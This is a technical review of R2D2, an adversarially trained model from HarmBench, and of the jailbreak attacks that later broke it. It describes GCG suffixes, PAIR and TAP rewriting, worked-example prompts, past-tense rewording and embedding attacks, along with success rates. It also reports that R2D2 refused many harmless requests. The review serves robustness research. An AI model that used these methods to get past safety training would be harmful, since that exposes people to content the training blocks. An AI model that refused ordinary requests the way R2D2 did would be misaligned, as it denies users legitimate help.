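# R2D2, HarmBench's adversarially trained language model, and the attacks that broke it

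## Jailbreaks and adversarial training before R2D2

R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) is a method that trains a language model to keep refusing harmful requests while an automated attack searches for input that will make it comply. The name also refers to the one 7-billion-parameter model that its inventors trained this way and released. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method in February 2024, alongside a benchmark for comparing attacks on language models and defenses against them. The R2D2 model resisted the attack used in its training better than any other model tested there. Other kinds of attack often succeeded, and within six months two papers had reported success rates of 98% and 100% against it.

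R2D2 combined research on jailbreaking chatbots with adversarial training, a technique that had worked, within limits, on image classifiers. The two lines of research had barely overlapped before.

### Refusals and the attacks on them

A language model learns from text scraped off the internet, including much that developers don't want a chatbot to repeat. After this initial training, developers use refusal training, which fine-tunes the model on examples and human ratings so that it declines harmful requests. The model can still produce harmful text, however. It will refuse a direct request for bomb-making instructions but may comply if asked in some other way. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to carry out a harmful request it was trained to refuse.

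Before mid-2023 most jailbreaks took human ingenuity, and attempts to find them by automatic search had mostly failed. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, got the search to work. Their attack, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), leaves the harmful request as it stands and appends a suffix of about twenty tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. The attacker first picks a target string t that begins a compliant answer, such as "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". If x is the whole prompt, suffix included, and f(t | x) is the probability that the model continues x with t, then GCG alters the suffix to lower the loss

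L(x) = −log f(t | x).

The loss is zero if the model is certain to open with t, and it rises as that opening becomes less likely. The attack relies on the model going on to give the harmful answer once it has begun by agreeing. Zou and colleagues did not use a complete harmful answer as the target because a request usually has many possible answers, and the attacker would be forcing the model toward just one. They also avoided using the word "Sure" alone, since a suffix that told the model to forget the request and do something harmless could produce that too.

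Tokens are discrete, so the attacker can't optimize a suffix by ordinary gradient descent. GCG instead uses the gradient of the loss to estimate which substitutions would lower it, and shortlists the 256 most promising tokens for each position in the suffix. It then draws 512 single-token swaps at random from the shortlists, runs the model on each, and keeps the swap with the lowest loss. After up to 500 rounds, Zou and colleagues jailbroke Vicuna 7B, an open model with light safety training, on 99 of 100 harmful requests, and the much better protected Llama 2 7B Chat on 56. The suffixes also worked on models whose weights the attackers had never seen. By trying several suffixes in turn, they jailbroke GPT-3.5 on 86.6% of requests, GPT-4 on 46.9%, and Claude 2 on only 2.1%.

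GCG, the best-known suffix attack, has two practical drawbacks. It needs the model's weights to compute gradients, and the suffixes it produces are usually gibberish. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) protected five open models with a filter that rejected any prompt whose wording was too improbable. At most 1% of the GCG prompts passed it.

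Rewriting attacks avoid both problems by having a second language model rephrase the request. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, in which an attacker model proposes a prompt, the target model answers, and a judge decides whether the answer counts as a jailbreak. If it doesn't, the attacker model sees the failed prompt, the answer and the verdict, and tries again. The attacker model's instructions suggest role-play, appeals to authority or a logical argument for complying. The resulting prompts are readable English, and the attack requires only the ability to send messages to the target model. On Vicuna 13B, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests, and its successful attacks took ten queries on average. GCG succeeded on 56% with a budget of about 256,000 queries per request. Both attacks rarely worked on Llama 2 7B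 Chat, where PAIR succeeded on 4% of requests and GCG on 2%.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into TAP, which writes several variations of a prompt at each step and discards the weak ones before sending the rest to the target. TAP jailbroke GPT-4 on 90% of requests, compared with 60% for PAIR, and used fewer queries. Most of the improvement came from branching, since success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48% when TAP wrote only one variation per step.

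A suffix attack adds a strange string to a plain request, while a rewriting attack replaces the request with a fluent version that frames it differently. Training a model to resist strange strings does not obviously prepare it for fluent rewrites.

### Adversarial training on images

Image classifiers had a similar weakness years earlier. A change to the pixels too small for a person to notice could make a network mislabel a picture it had got right. The remedy that lasted was adversarial training, which means attacking the model as it learns and training it on the attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated it as a min-max problem:

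min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the model's parameters, x an image, y its correct label, L the loss and E the average over the data. The attacker adds a change δ, drawn from a set S of permitted changes. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the permitted change that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts θ to keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, the trainer repeatedly takes a batch of images, alters each one with a few gradient steps that increase the loss, then trains the model on the altered images with their correct labels.

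Much depends on how the set S is defined. For CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, Mądry and colleagues let the attacker shift each color value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 256. Every image in that range looks the same to a person, so the model should give them all the same label. A model with near-zero loss over all of S would be immune to every attack in S, including those not yet invented. Their networks fell short of that but were much more robust than ordinary ones. On handwritten digits, an ordinary network dropped from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under a simple one-step attack, while the adversarially trained one kept 89.3% under the hardest attack they ran. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under attack.

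In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven worked only by spoiling the gradients that attackers follow. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Their attacks on the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did no better than those its inventors had reported.

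Adversarial training had two limitations that matter for R2D2. Athalye and colleagues noted that training against one measure of distortion gives only limited protection against attacks that use another. Mądry and colleagues found that the training attack has to be strong. When large changes were allowed, networks trained on the one-step attack learned to handle it but showed no robustness to a multi-step one.

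### Why language models are a different problem

Mazeika and colleagues compare adversarial attacks on images with jailbreaking, which they call automated red teaming, and the two differ in nearly every respect. An image attacker must start from a given picture, preserve its meaning and keep any changes within a set bound, whereas a jailbreaker can write the prompt from scratch and submit any text. Jain and colleagues add that nobody inspects the prompts, so an attacker has little reason to hide the manipulation; the only hard limit is the length of text the model accepts.

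The aim of adversarial training therefore also has to change for language models. With images, it aims to keep the model's output the same when the input changes slightly. But a jailbreak need not be a slight change to an existing input. Developers want a language model never to produce certain outputs, whatever the input, so training has to restrict the outputs themselves.

One can still write the task in min-max form. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) does this for suffix attacks by letting S contain every string of m tokens that an attacker could append. The attacker's goal also changes, from making the right answer unlikely to making one particular harmful answer likely. The number of strings in S grows exponentially with m, so no search comes close to covering them all. S also leaves out attacks that aren't suffixes,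 such as a PAIR prompt that recasts the request as a scene in a novel, so even if a model were robust to every string in S, the min-max guarantee would not cover PAIR.

Zou and colleagues ended their GCG paper by asking whether developers could train models against such attacks. By early 2024 hardly anyone had tried, mainly because generating the attacks took so much computation. The CIFAR-10 training needed seven gradient steps per attack, whereas GCG needed about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-center graphics processor, to produce one test case against a 7-billion-parameter model, according to Mazeika and colleagues. At that rate, the attacks alone would take more than 1,300 processor-hours for a modest run of 500 training updates with eight new attacks each.

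Jain and colleagues tried to avoid this by fine-tuning LLaMA 7B to answer harmful prompts with an apology. The prompts were written by people for an earlier red-teaming project and made up a fifth of the samples, with ordinary instruction data making up the rest. GCG succeeded 96% of the time with or without the added prompts. When they instead added the prompts in a further round of fine-tuning, on a model that already followed instructions, GCG succeeded 95% of the time. When they also trained the model away from the harmful answers in the dataset, it broke down and repeated single words.

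This is weak evidence against adversarial training because, as Jain and colleagues point out, no attack ran against the model while it trained. Even the best of these models also complied with 89% of harmful requests without any attack, so GCG had hardly any refusals to overcome. The experiment does show that a fixed list of prompts is a poor substitute for attacks generated during training. Mazeika and colleagues mention one other effort from the same period, by Ge and colleagues, which generated new attacks four times during training. Mazeika and colleagues instead ran GCG throughout R2D2's training, and trained the model to refuse requests that carried the resulting suffixes.

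### What HarmBench measures

Success rates from different papers could hardly be compared. Zou and colleagues reported 99% for GCG on Vicuna and Chao and colleagues reported 56%, but they used different model sizes, requests and judges. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine evaluation set-ups in earlier work, and found that the length of the answers alone could change a success rate by up to 30%.

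HarmBench fixes these choices. Its text portion has 400 behaviors, meaning specific harmful things a model might do. Of these, 200 are standard requests that stand on their own, 100 are contextual, with a supporting passage that the request refers to, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. For a behavior y, an attack g produces N test cases x₁ to x_N, and the target model f answers each one. The attack success rate is

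ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) · Σ c(f(xᵢ), y),

where the judge c returns 1 if the answer carries out the behavior and 0 if not. So the rate counts test cases.

Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 13B model to judge all answers except those to copyright requests, for which a program checks whether passages of the protected text appear. The model's judgments matched human labels 93.2% of the time, compared with 88.4% for a GPT-4 judge from earlier work and 69.9% for the older method of searching the answer for stock refusal phrases. It counts any genuine attempt as a success for the attacker, even a keylogger full of bugs. That is the right choice for measuring refusal, but it means that a high attack success rate doesn't measure how dangerous the answers were.

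### Unseen attacks and adaptive attacks

Saying that a defense "fails against new attacks" can mean two things, and the case of R2D2 is hard to understand without distinguishing them.

An unseen attack is a type of attack that the defense did not use in training. PAIR, for example, is unseen for a model trained only against GCG. Chao and colleagues published PAIR months before R2D2 existed, so they can't have designed it to target R2D2.

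An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defense. Jain and colleagues first tested a defense in which a language model paraphrased every prompt before it reached the target model. This scrambled the GCG suffixes and cut their success rate on Vicuna 7B from 79% to 5%. They then considered an attacker who knew about the paraphraser and could run GCG on it too, looking for an input that makes it repeat the harmful suffix word for word. With an open model as the paraphraser, they found an input that made it reproduce all ten tokens of an adversarial string.

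An attack is adaptive in this sense if its designer studied the defense. PAIR adjusts its prompts to the target's replies as it runs, but it isn't adaptive because it does this in the same way for every target. An attack can be both unseen and adaptive.

The history of image defenses suggests that adaptive attacks are the harder test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke all thirteen of the published defenses it examined, although the inventors of almost all of them had done some adaptive evaluation. A common mistake in those evaluations was to reuse an attack designed for an earlier defense. The paper concludes that adaptive evaluation cannot be automated, because each defense needs an attack fitted to it.

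HarmBench uses the same 18 attack methods for every model, so it can test a defense against unseen attacks but can't show much about adaptive ones. Mazeika and colleagues knew this and called adaptive attacks vital, but argued that the problem mostly affects add-ons such as filters, and that a fixed set of attacks makes it easier to judge defenses built into the model. That looks optimistic, because one of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke was a new activation function, which is part of the model itself.

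## April to July 2024: two simple attacks that R2D2 did not withstand

Two months after HarmBench appeared, three researchers at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, published *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024). They assembled a separate attack for each model they tested, including R2D2. They used 50 requests from AdvBench, the collection that Zou and colleagues had released with GCG, so each request is worth two percentage points of the success rate. A request counted as broken only if GPT-4, acting as the judge, rated the answer 10 out of 10.

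The attacks had three main parts: a prompt template, random search and self-transfer. The template wraps the request in fixed instructions that press the model to comply. Random search works on a suffix of about 25 tokens. It changes a few tokens at random and keeps the change if the model becomes more likely to begin its answer with a compliant word. Unlike GCG, it needs no gradients, only the model's next-token probabilities. Self-transfer starts the search for a hard request from a suffix that already worked on an easier one.

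On Llama 2 7B Chat, the template alone never worked, random search raised the success rate to 50%, and self-transfer brought it to 100%. The same sequence rarely worked on R2D2.

| Attack on R2D2 | GPT-4 judge | Rule-based judge |
|---|---|---|
| Standard template | 8% | 18% |
| Standard template, random search and self-transfer | 12% | 12% |
| Prompt with a worked example | 90% | 86% |
| Prompt with a worked example, and random search | 100% | 98% |

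Replacing the template raised the attack's success rate from 12% to 90%. Andriushchenko and colleagues reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse one prompt structure, a request followed by an adversarial suffix. They tried a different structure that included an example of a harmful answer for the model to imitate. With this prompt, R2D2 complied with 45 of the 50 requests without any search, and random search succeeded on the other five.

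This weakness was specific to R2D2. The same prompt, used alone, failed on every request against the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat. With random search and self-transfer, it succeeded on 76% and 88% of requests respectively, while the standard template combined with the same methods succeeded on 100% for both models.

The 100% success rate changes little with the choice of judge. Llama-3 70B, a larger open model, also scored the final attack at 100%, the rule-based search for refusal phrases scored it at 98%, and Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 2 scored it at 96%. One of the 50 successes is weaker evidence, because the worked example answers the same request and R2D2's answer repeats the example's first three steps word for word. This affects the score by at most two points.

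### Had R2D2 only blocked GCG's gradients?

Most of the image defenses that Athalye and colleagues examined had only spoiled the attacker's gradients, and R2D2 may have done the same. Mazeika and colleagues found that GCG could not reach a low loss on R2D2, although it easily did so on Zephyr 7B, a model built from the same base without R2D2's adversarial training. This could mean that hardly any suffix would have worked on R2D2, or that plenty would have but the gradients no longer led GCG to them.

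Random search doesn't use gradients, so it should help to tell these apart. Its success rate was only 12%. This is weak evidence that R2D2's resistance to suffixes was partly real, because random search also relies on small improvements in a probability and can get stuck where GCG does. Compared with the template alone, random search succeeded on two more requests according to the GPT-4 judge and three fewer according to the rule-based judge.

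A longer search might also have done better. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) describes GCG attacks on other adversarially trained models, whose only task was to avoid the word "purple". Adversarial training made GCG harder to run, but the attack still found working suffixes, in some cases with 200 or 300 tokens and more than 2,000 steps. Longer suffixes don't always help, though. When Andriushchenko and colleagues varied the suffix length for random search on Gemma-7B, about 25 tokens worked best and 60 worked worst.

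HarmBench contains better evidence that R2D2 did not merely hide its gradients. One of its attacks computes GCG suffixes on four Llama 2 and Vicuna models, then tries them on every other model, so it does not use the target's own gradients. These suffixes succeeded 61.1% of the time on Zephyr 7B and 0.0% of the time on R2D2. Some of them should have worked on R2D2 if it had only hidden its gradients.

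Suffixes made R2D2 refuse more. Across HarmBench's 400 text behaviors, plain requests succeeded 14.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for requests with a GCG suffix computed on R2D2 itself and 0% for requests with a transferred suffix. Zephyr 7B complied about two-thirds of the time in all three cases. R2D2 seems to have learned to treat a strange string after a request as a reason to refuse, which fits Andriushchenko and colleagues' explanation. This made it robust to suffixes, but there is little reason to expect that robustness to carry over to prompts without one.

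Gradients could still guide an attack on R2D2 if the attacker did not have to use real tokens. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, published in June 2024, reports a test of R2D2 with an attack that adjusts embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. A person typing into a chatbot couldn't do this, but the test shows whether the gradients are useful to an attacker. The attack succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 7.8% for GCG in the same tests.

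The 46.3% success rate may be an underestimate. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024), a better-tuned version of the embedding attack, with several answers sampled per attempt, reached 100% on two other defended models, where the original version had reached 15.7% and 9.6%.

So blocked gradients can't fully explain R2D2's results against GCG. They may have contributed, since GCG has to search over discrete tokens, and none of these experiments measured how many working suffixes a much longer search would have found.

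### Requests in the past tense

In July, two of the three EPFL researchers published *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024). Their attack needs no suffix, worked example or access to the model's probabilities. It uses GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. They tried up to 20 rewordings of each of 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public jailbreaking benchmark, and counted a request as broken if at least one answer was harmful.

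"Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?" tested the same past-tense rewording on eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attack was not part of R2D2's training, but it was not adaptive either, because nothing in it depended on how R2D2 worked. The paper also tested a future-tense version.

| Requests put to R2D2 | GPT-4 judge | Llama-3 70B judge | Rule-based judge |
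|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, present tense | 23% | 21% | 34% |
| Past tense, up to 20 attempts | 98% | 56% | 79% |
| Future tense, up to 20 attempts | 94% | 65% | 87% |

As judged by GPT-4, R2D2 complied more often than the other seven models with both plain and past-tense requests. The others complied with at most 6% of plain requests, and putting requests in the past tense raised their rates to between 27% (Llama-3 8B) and 88% (GPT-4o).

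Rewriting requests in the past tense raised the attack success rate against R2D2 by 75 percentage points according to GPT-4, 45 according to the rule-based judge and 35 according to Llama-3 70B. The Llama-3 judge's instructions require specific harmful details that address the original request, and a model can answer a question about history in general terms, without those details. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed this in OpenAI's o1 models, whose answers often counted as jailbreaks but would have been less useful to an attacker.

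Repeated attempts also magnify a judge's mistakes. Suppose that a judge wrongly passes 5% of harmless answers, and that its errors are independent. Over 20 harmless answers, the chance that it passes at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

This is only an illustration, because nobody measured the judges' error rates on R2D2's answers, but it is a reason to distrust the 98%. Rewording helped a great deal according to all three judges' ratings, but it is much less certain that nearly every request drew a detailed harmful answer. The 100% from April is more reliable, because GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B both gave that figure.

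The future tense worked less well than the past tense on the other seven models, according to all three judges. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its success rate was 5%, compared with 53% for the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models may treat questions about history as more innocent than questions about what someone might do, or that refusal training contains more examples about the future. Neither explanation fits R2D2, where the future tense's success rate was only four points lower according to the GPT-4 judge and eight or nine points higher according to the other two. Turning the request into a question in either tense seems to have been enough against R2D2.

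Like R2D2, GPT-4o resisted GCG suffixes but was vulnerable to rewording. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested it with suffixes optimized on Vicuna. By the Llama-3 judge, these suffixes succeeded on 1% of requests, while rewording requests in the past tense succeeded on 65%.

### Comparing the numbers

None of these rates can be compared directly with HarmBench's. Andriushchenko and colleagues compare their 100% with the 61% that HarmBench recorded for TAP against R2D2, but they note that the requests and judges differ. The 61% average also includes requests for copyrighted text, where attacks seldom succeed. On standard requests, TAP had already reached 76.5%.

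The number of attempts also differs. HarmBench takes one answer per test case and always uses the model's most probable next token, so the answer is the same each time. The April attack allowed up to 10,000 search steps per run and up to ten restarts. The July attack sampled the models' answers at random and allowed up to 20 attempts per request. On GPT-4o, the extra attempts raised the past-tense attack's success rate from 57% of requests on the first attempt to 88% within 20.

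The results on plain requests are harder to reconcile. R2D2 complied with 23% of them in the July paper but with only 1.0% of HarmBench's standard requests. The judge is unlikely to be the main cause, since the rate was above 20% under all three July judges. The system prompt, the standing instruction placed before the conversation, is also unlikely to be the main cause, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion kept the one from HarmBench. Random sampling may have contributed, since it sometimes produces an answer that always choosing the most probable token would not.

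The choice of requests probably matters most. HarmBench's standard requests are modeled on AdvBench and on the dataset from an earlier red-teaming competition. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), 18% of JailbreakBench's requests came from AdvBench and 27% from the competition and HarmBench, so more than half came from elsewhere. R2D2 was very sensitive to differences between requests. Within HarmBench, it complied with 1.0% of plain standard requests but 48.0% of plain contextual ones, which come with a supporting passage.

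R2D2 also had little other safety training. Its base model, Zephyr 7B, complied with 83% of plain standard requests, so nearly all of R2D2's refusals must have come from training on requests with adversarial suffixes. This makes the July ranking a poor test of adversarial training in general. Most of the other seven models had ordinary refusal training on a wide range of requests, and R2D2 might have resisted the attacks better if it had started from a model like that.

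### Training against the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion think their attack worked because the models had seen few refusals of past-tense requests in training and did not apply what they had learned to such requests. They tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI allows customers to do. They took 50 of the 100 JailbreakBench requests, made 394 past-tense rewordings of them, and paired each rewording with a refusal. They tested the model on the other 50 requests.

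They mixed the refusals with ordinary conversations in four proportions. They also measured over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) on 100 borderline but acceptable requests about similar topics.

| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense success rate, GPT-4 judge | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

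A little training on the attack was enough to stop it, even for requests the model had not seen in training. This supports the explanation, at least for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the mixes that stopped the attack almost completely, the model also refused at least 22 of the 100 acceptable requests. The 2% mix looks like a better compromise. For comparison, Llama-3 8B refused 19% of the acceptable requests, and 27% of the past-tense attacks on it succeeded. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve the trade-off.

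In this experiment, as with R2D2, training a model on one kind of attack made it resist that kind on new requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report only past-tense results for the fine-tuned models, so the experiment doesn't show whether future-tense requests or PAIR prompts would have worked on them.

### Can a fixed set of attacks measure robustness?

Mazeika and colleagues thought a "pre-existing battery of attacks" was good enough for testing defenses built into a model. Andriushchenko and colleagues disagreed, writing that large static suites such as HarmBench "can still lead to a significant overestimation of robustness". No single method had worked well on all their targets, so they recommended combining existing attacks with ones adapted to the model being tested.

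R2D2 supports them only in part. HarmBench's static suite had already exposed the model's weakness to rewriting attacks, and Mazeika and colleagues suggested that adversarial training might need several diverse attacks. The results for individual attacks showed that R2D2 was far from robust, but its average attack success rate was misleading. R2D2 ranked third among all the models tested because many of the attacks in the suite were suffix attacks, which had a success rate close to zero against it.

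HarmBench overestimated Llama 2's robustness much more than R2D2's. No attack in HarmBench reached a 40% success rate against the 13B or 70B version of Llama 2, but the adaptive attack reached 100% on both.

The two EPFL papers also expose different faults in a static suite. The worked-example prompt came from considering how Mazeika and colleagues had trained R2D2, and a suite fixed in advance can't adapt its attacks to a model's training in this way. The past-tense attack was a static attack that didn't require considering R2D2's training, and HarmBench lacked it only because nobody had yet published it. Adding it would have fixed that omission, but the suite would still have lacked other attacks not yet published.

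Andriushchenko soon joined Long Phan, Dan Hendrycks and others from the HarmBench team on *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, which describes R2D2 as showing "limited generalization to various attacks". In 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* again argued against static evaluation, using adaptive attacks on newer defenses.

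## Since May 2024: successors to R2D2 and stricter tests

R2D2 took a lot of compute to train because GCG is slow, and training on suffixes left the model vulnerable to reworded requests. Later methods tried to fix both problems. In May 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues replaced GCG with an attack on the model's embeddings to reduce the compute needed. They also found that R2D2 refused many harmless requests.

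### Attacking embeddings instead of tokens

Unlike GCG, an attack on embeddings can follow the gradient directly, as with the pixels of an image. Xhonneux and colleagues add a small vector δᵢ, of length at most ε, to the embedding of each token in a harmful request x. The attack repeats the step

δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log f(t | x + δ)),

where t is a harmful answer and α the step size. After ten steps, the model trains on the altered request. The shifted embeddings usually match no real token, but Xhonneux and colleagues hoped that a model trained to resist them would also resist attacks made of real tokens.

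They built two training methods on this attack. CAT keeps R2D2's three training goals: make a refusal more likely, make the harmful answer less likely, and preserve the model's behavior in ordinary conversations. CAPO does without the ordinary conversations. If r is the refusal and f₀ is the model before training, CAPO computes

h = log [f(r | x + δ) / f₀(r | x)] − log [f(t | x + δ) / f₀(t | x)]

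and minimizes (h − 1/(2β))², where β is a constant. The quantity h measures how far training has moved the model toward refusing and away from the harmful answer. CAPO aims for a fixed value of h instead of pushing it ever higher, which keeps the model close to its original behavior and stops it from learning to refuse everything.

Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that training R2D2 took 165.6 million forward and backward passes through the model, 299 times as many as CAPO and about 708 times as many as CAT. The difference in processor time was probably much smaller. *MIXAT* (2025), a later paper on adversarial training, lists 16 hours on eight A100 processors for R2D2, a figure from Mazeika and colleagues, and under seven hours on two for CAT, which is about a tenth of the processor time. Xhonneux and colleagues seem to have overestimated R2D2's processor time. They timed one update at 1,568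 seconds on a single A100, which would put the whole run at about 870 processor-hours, compared with 128 from the figures in *MIXAT*.

### The harmless requests that R2D2 refused

HarmBench's harmful requests tend to be commands that begin with words like "Tell me" or "Give instructions". When Xhonneux and colleagues chatted with R2D2, it refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" They then wrote 40 harmless commands, such as "Explain how to bake a chocolate cake", and checked the answers by hand. R2D2 refused 23 of them, while Zephyr 7B without adversarial training answered all 40.

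*MIXAT* repeated the test, and R2D2 refused 28 of the 40. It also refused 166 of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest, a public test of over-refusal, while Zephyr refused three.

The usual tests of a model's usefulness did not detect this because, unlike safety tests, they leave out the chat template, the markers that show a chat model where the user's turn ends and its own begins. These tests include the standard versions of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and ARC, a set of science questions. Without the template, R2D2 scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly above Zephyr's 60.3%. ARC also gives the model no opportunity to refuse, because it checks which of the listed answers the model assigns the highest probability.

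With the template on, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions and Zephyr refused none. In *MIXAT*, adding the template lowered R2D2's MMLU score from 56.1% to 47.8%, but Zephyr's only from 56.2% to 55.6%. MT-Bench, a test of how well a model converses, does use the template, and adversarial training lowered R2D2's score on it only somewhat. Xhonneux and colleagues think R2D2 could still look useful there because many of its refusals depended on phrasing.

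CAT only partly solved the problem. The Zephyr model trained with CAT answered nearly all of the 40 harmless commands but refused 217 of the MMLU questions.

R2D2's sensitivity to phrasing may help explain why rephrasing requests as questions about the past worked so well against it. Politeness alone was much less effective. When Xhonneux and colleagues reworded 40 harmful requests politely, R2D2 complied with five of them, according to HarmBench's judge. The true number may be higher, since they found several harmful answers that the judge had marked as safe.

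### Did CAT make models more robust than R2D2?

Xhonneux and colleagues compared the methods on 40 of HarmBench's requests. Their attacks included AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, and a prompt containing 64 examples of compliant answers.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Zephyr 7B with CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 75% | 0% | 5% |
| AutoDAN | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 87.5% | 60% | 10% |
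| 64 compliant examples | 97.5% | 42.5% | 0% |

CAT did slightly worse than R2D2 against GCG and much better against the two attacks that had worked on R2D2. This suggests that robustness to shifted embeddings carries over to some attacks that don't use a suffix. But it didn't carry over on every model. After CAT, PAIR still succeeded on 77.5% of requests against Mistral 7B, and on 40% against Phi-3-Mini, the same as before.

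The PAIR comparison is also unreliable. The paper's text gives R2D2's rate as 40%, but its results table gives 60%. More importantly, PAIR's results vary a lot from run to run. In *MIXAT*, three PAIR runs against the same CAT-trained Zephyr succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of requests, while the one run against R2D2 succeeded on 7.5%. Samples of 40 requests are too small to show which model resists PAIR better.

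Xhonneux and colleagues also ran the adaptive attack that had reached a 100% success rate on R2D2 in April. It failed on all 39 requests they tried against the CAT-trained Zephyr, and its success rate on Phi-3-Mini fell from 100% to 0% after CAT. They did not run it on R2D2. They used the commands published with the attack and did not redesign it to target CAT, so this tested CAT against an unseen attack, not an adaptive one. The standard version of the attack had rarely worked on R2D2 either.

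### Adding reworded requests to the training

A small shift in the embeddings of "how to build a bomb" stays close to that sentence. A PAIR prompt that wraps the request in a story may be much further away. MixAT, the method that *MIXAT* introduces, therefore rewords the request first and then shifts the embeddings of the reworded version. If R(x) is the set of rewordings of x, the attacks used in training come from

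S = { x′ + δ : x′ ∈ R(x), ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }.

The rewordings come from PAP, an attack in which a language model rewrites a request using one of 40 persuasion techniques. About half of the training batches use these rewordings, and the rest use the original requests.

*MIXAT* also uses a stricter test. It runs seven attacks, including the plain request, on each of 40 HarmBench requests, and counts the model as failing on a request if any of the seven succeeds. The table shows four of the attacks and the combined result.

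| Model | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Human-written jailbreaks | Any of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 65% | 7.5% | 0% | 45% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr 7B trained on rewordings only | 2.5% | 15% | 55% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr 7B with CAT | 40% | 42.5% | 5% | 5% | 70% |
| Zephyr 7B with MixAT | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 5% | 15% |

The average success rate of the seven attacks against R2D2 was 21%, but an attacker who could try all seven would have succeeded on 31 of the 40 requests. The average is much lower because different attacks broke different requests and several attacks rarely worked. The combined rate is more realistic because a real attacker can keep trying until something works. However, it grows with the number of attacks and accumulates the judge's mistakes, so it is only comparable between models that faced the same attacks.

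The model trained only on rewordings and R2D2 had each learned to resist the kind of attack they trained on. The first resisted PAP, but GCG broke it on 55% of requests. R2D2 resisted GCG, but PAP broke it on 65%. The combined attacks succeeded equally often against both models.

MixAT did better than either. A variant that trained on rewordings and shifted embeddings separately, instead of combining them, did worse in eight of the nine mixes tested. Preparing all the attacks in advance on the original model, instead of generating them during training, raised the combined attack success rate from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama-3 8B.

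With MixAT, the combined rate was 7.5% on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 but 52.5% on Mistral 7B, where GCG alone succeeded on 40% of requests. Adding some GCG suffixes to the training lowered the combined rate on Zephyr to 7.5% but made training cost about eight times as much. Zephyr with MixAT still refused about a quarter of XSTest's harmless requests, and Llama-3 8B with MixAT refused 60%.

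PAIR's 7.5% success rate against R2D2 in this comparison is probably misleading. TAP's success rate against R2D2 was only 15%, compared with 61% in HarmBench. On 40 harmful requests from XSTest, which are worded differently from HarmBench's, PAIR succeeded against R2D2 on 87.5% and TAP on 62.5%. No attack in this second test worked on the MixAT model. The gap between R2D2's results on the two sets of requests fits the evidence that its robustness depended on the phrasing of its training requests, although the large variation between PAIR runs makes the size of the gap uncertain.

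### Why would embedding attacks help against real tokens?

It isn't obvious why training on shifted embeddings should help against attacks made of real tokens. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) use a much simpler model to look for an explanation.

They analyze a linear transformer, a stripped-down relative of the networks behind language models. It sees N solved examples of a regression problem and has to predict the answer to a new one. A matrix W converts each input into an embedding. During training, an attacker may shift the embedding of every solved example by up to ε. In the test, the attacker instead shifts the last M inputs themselves by up to ρ, which plays the role of an adversarial suffix. Fu and Wang prove that the trained model's error under attack is at most

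O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1).

The σᵢ are the singular values of W, which describe how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. As ε grows, the denominator grows and the limit on the error falls. Intuitively, W turns any shift in the input into a shift in the embedding, so a model that has learned to withstand all small embedding shifts also withstands the input shifts that cause them.

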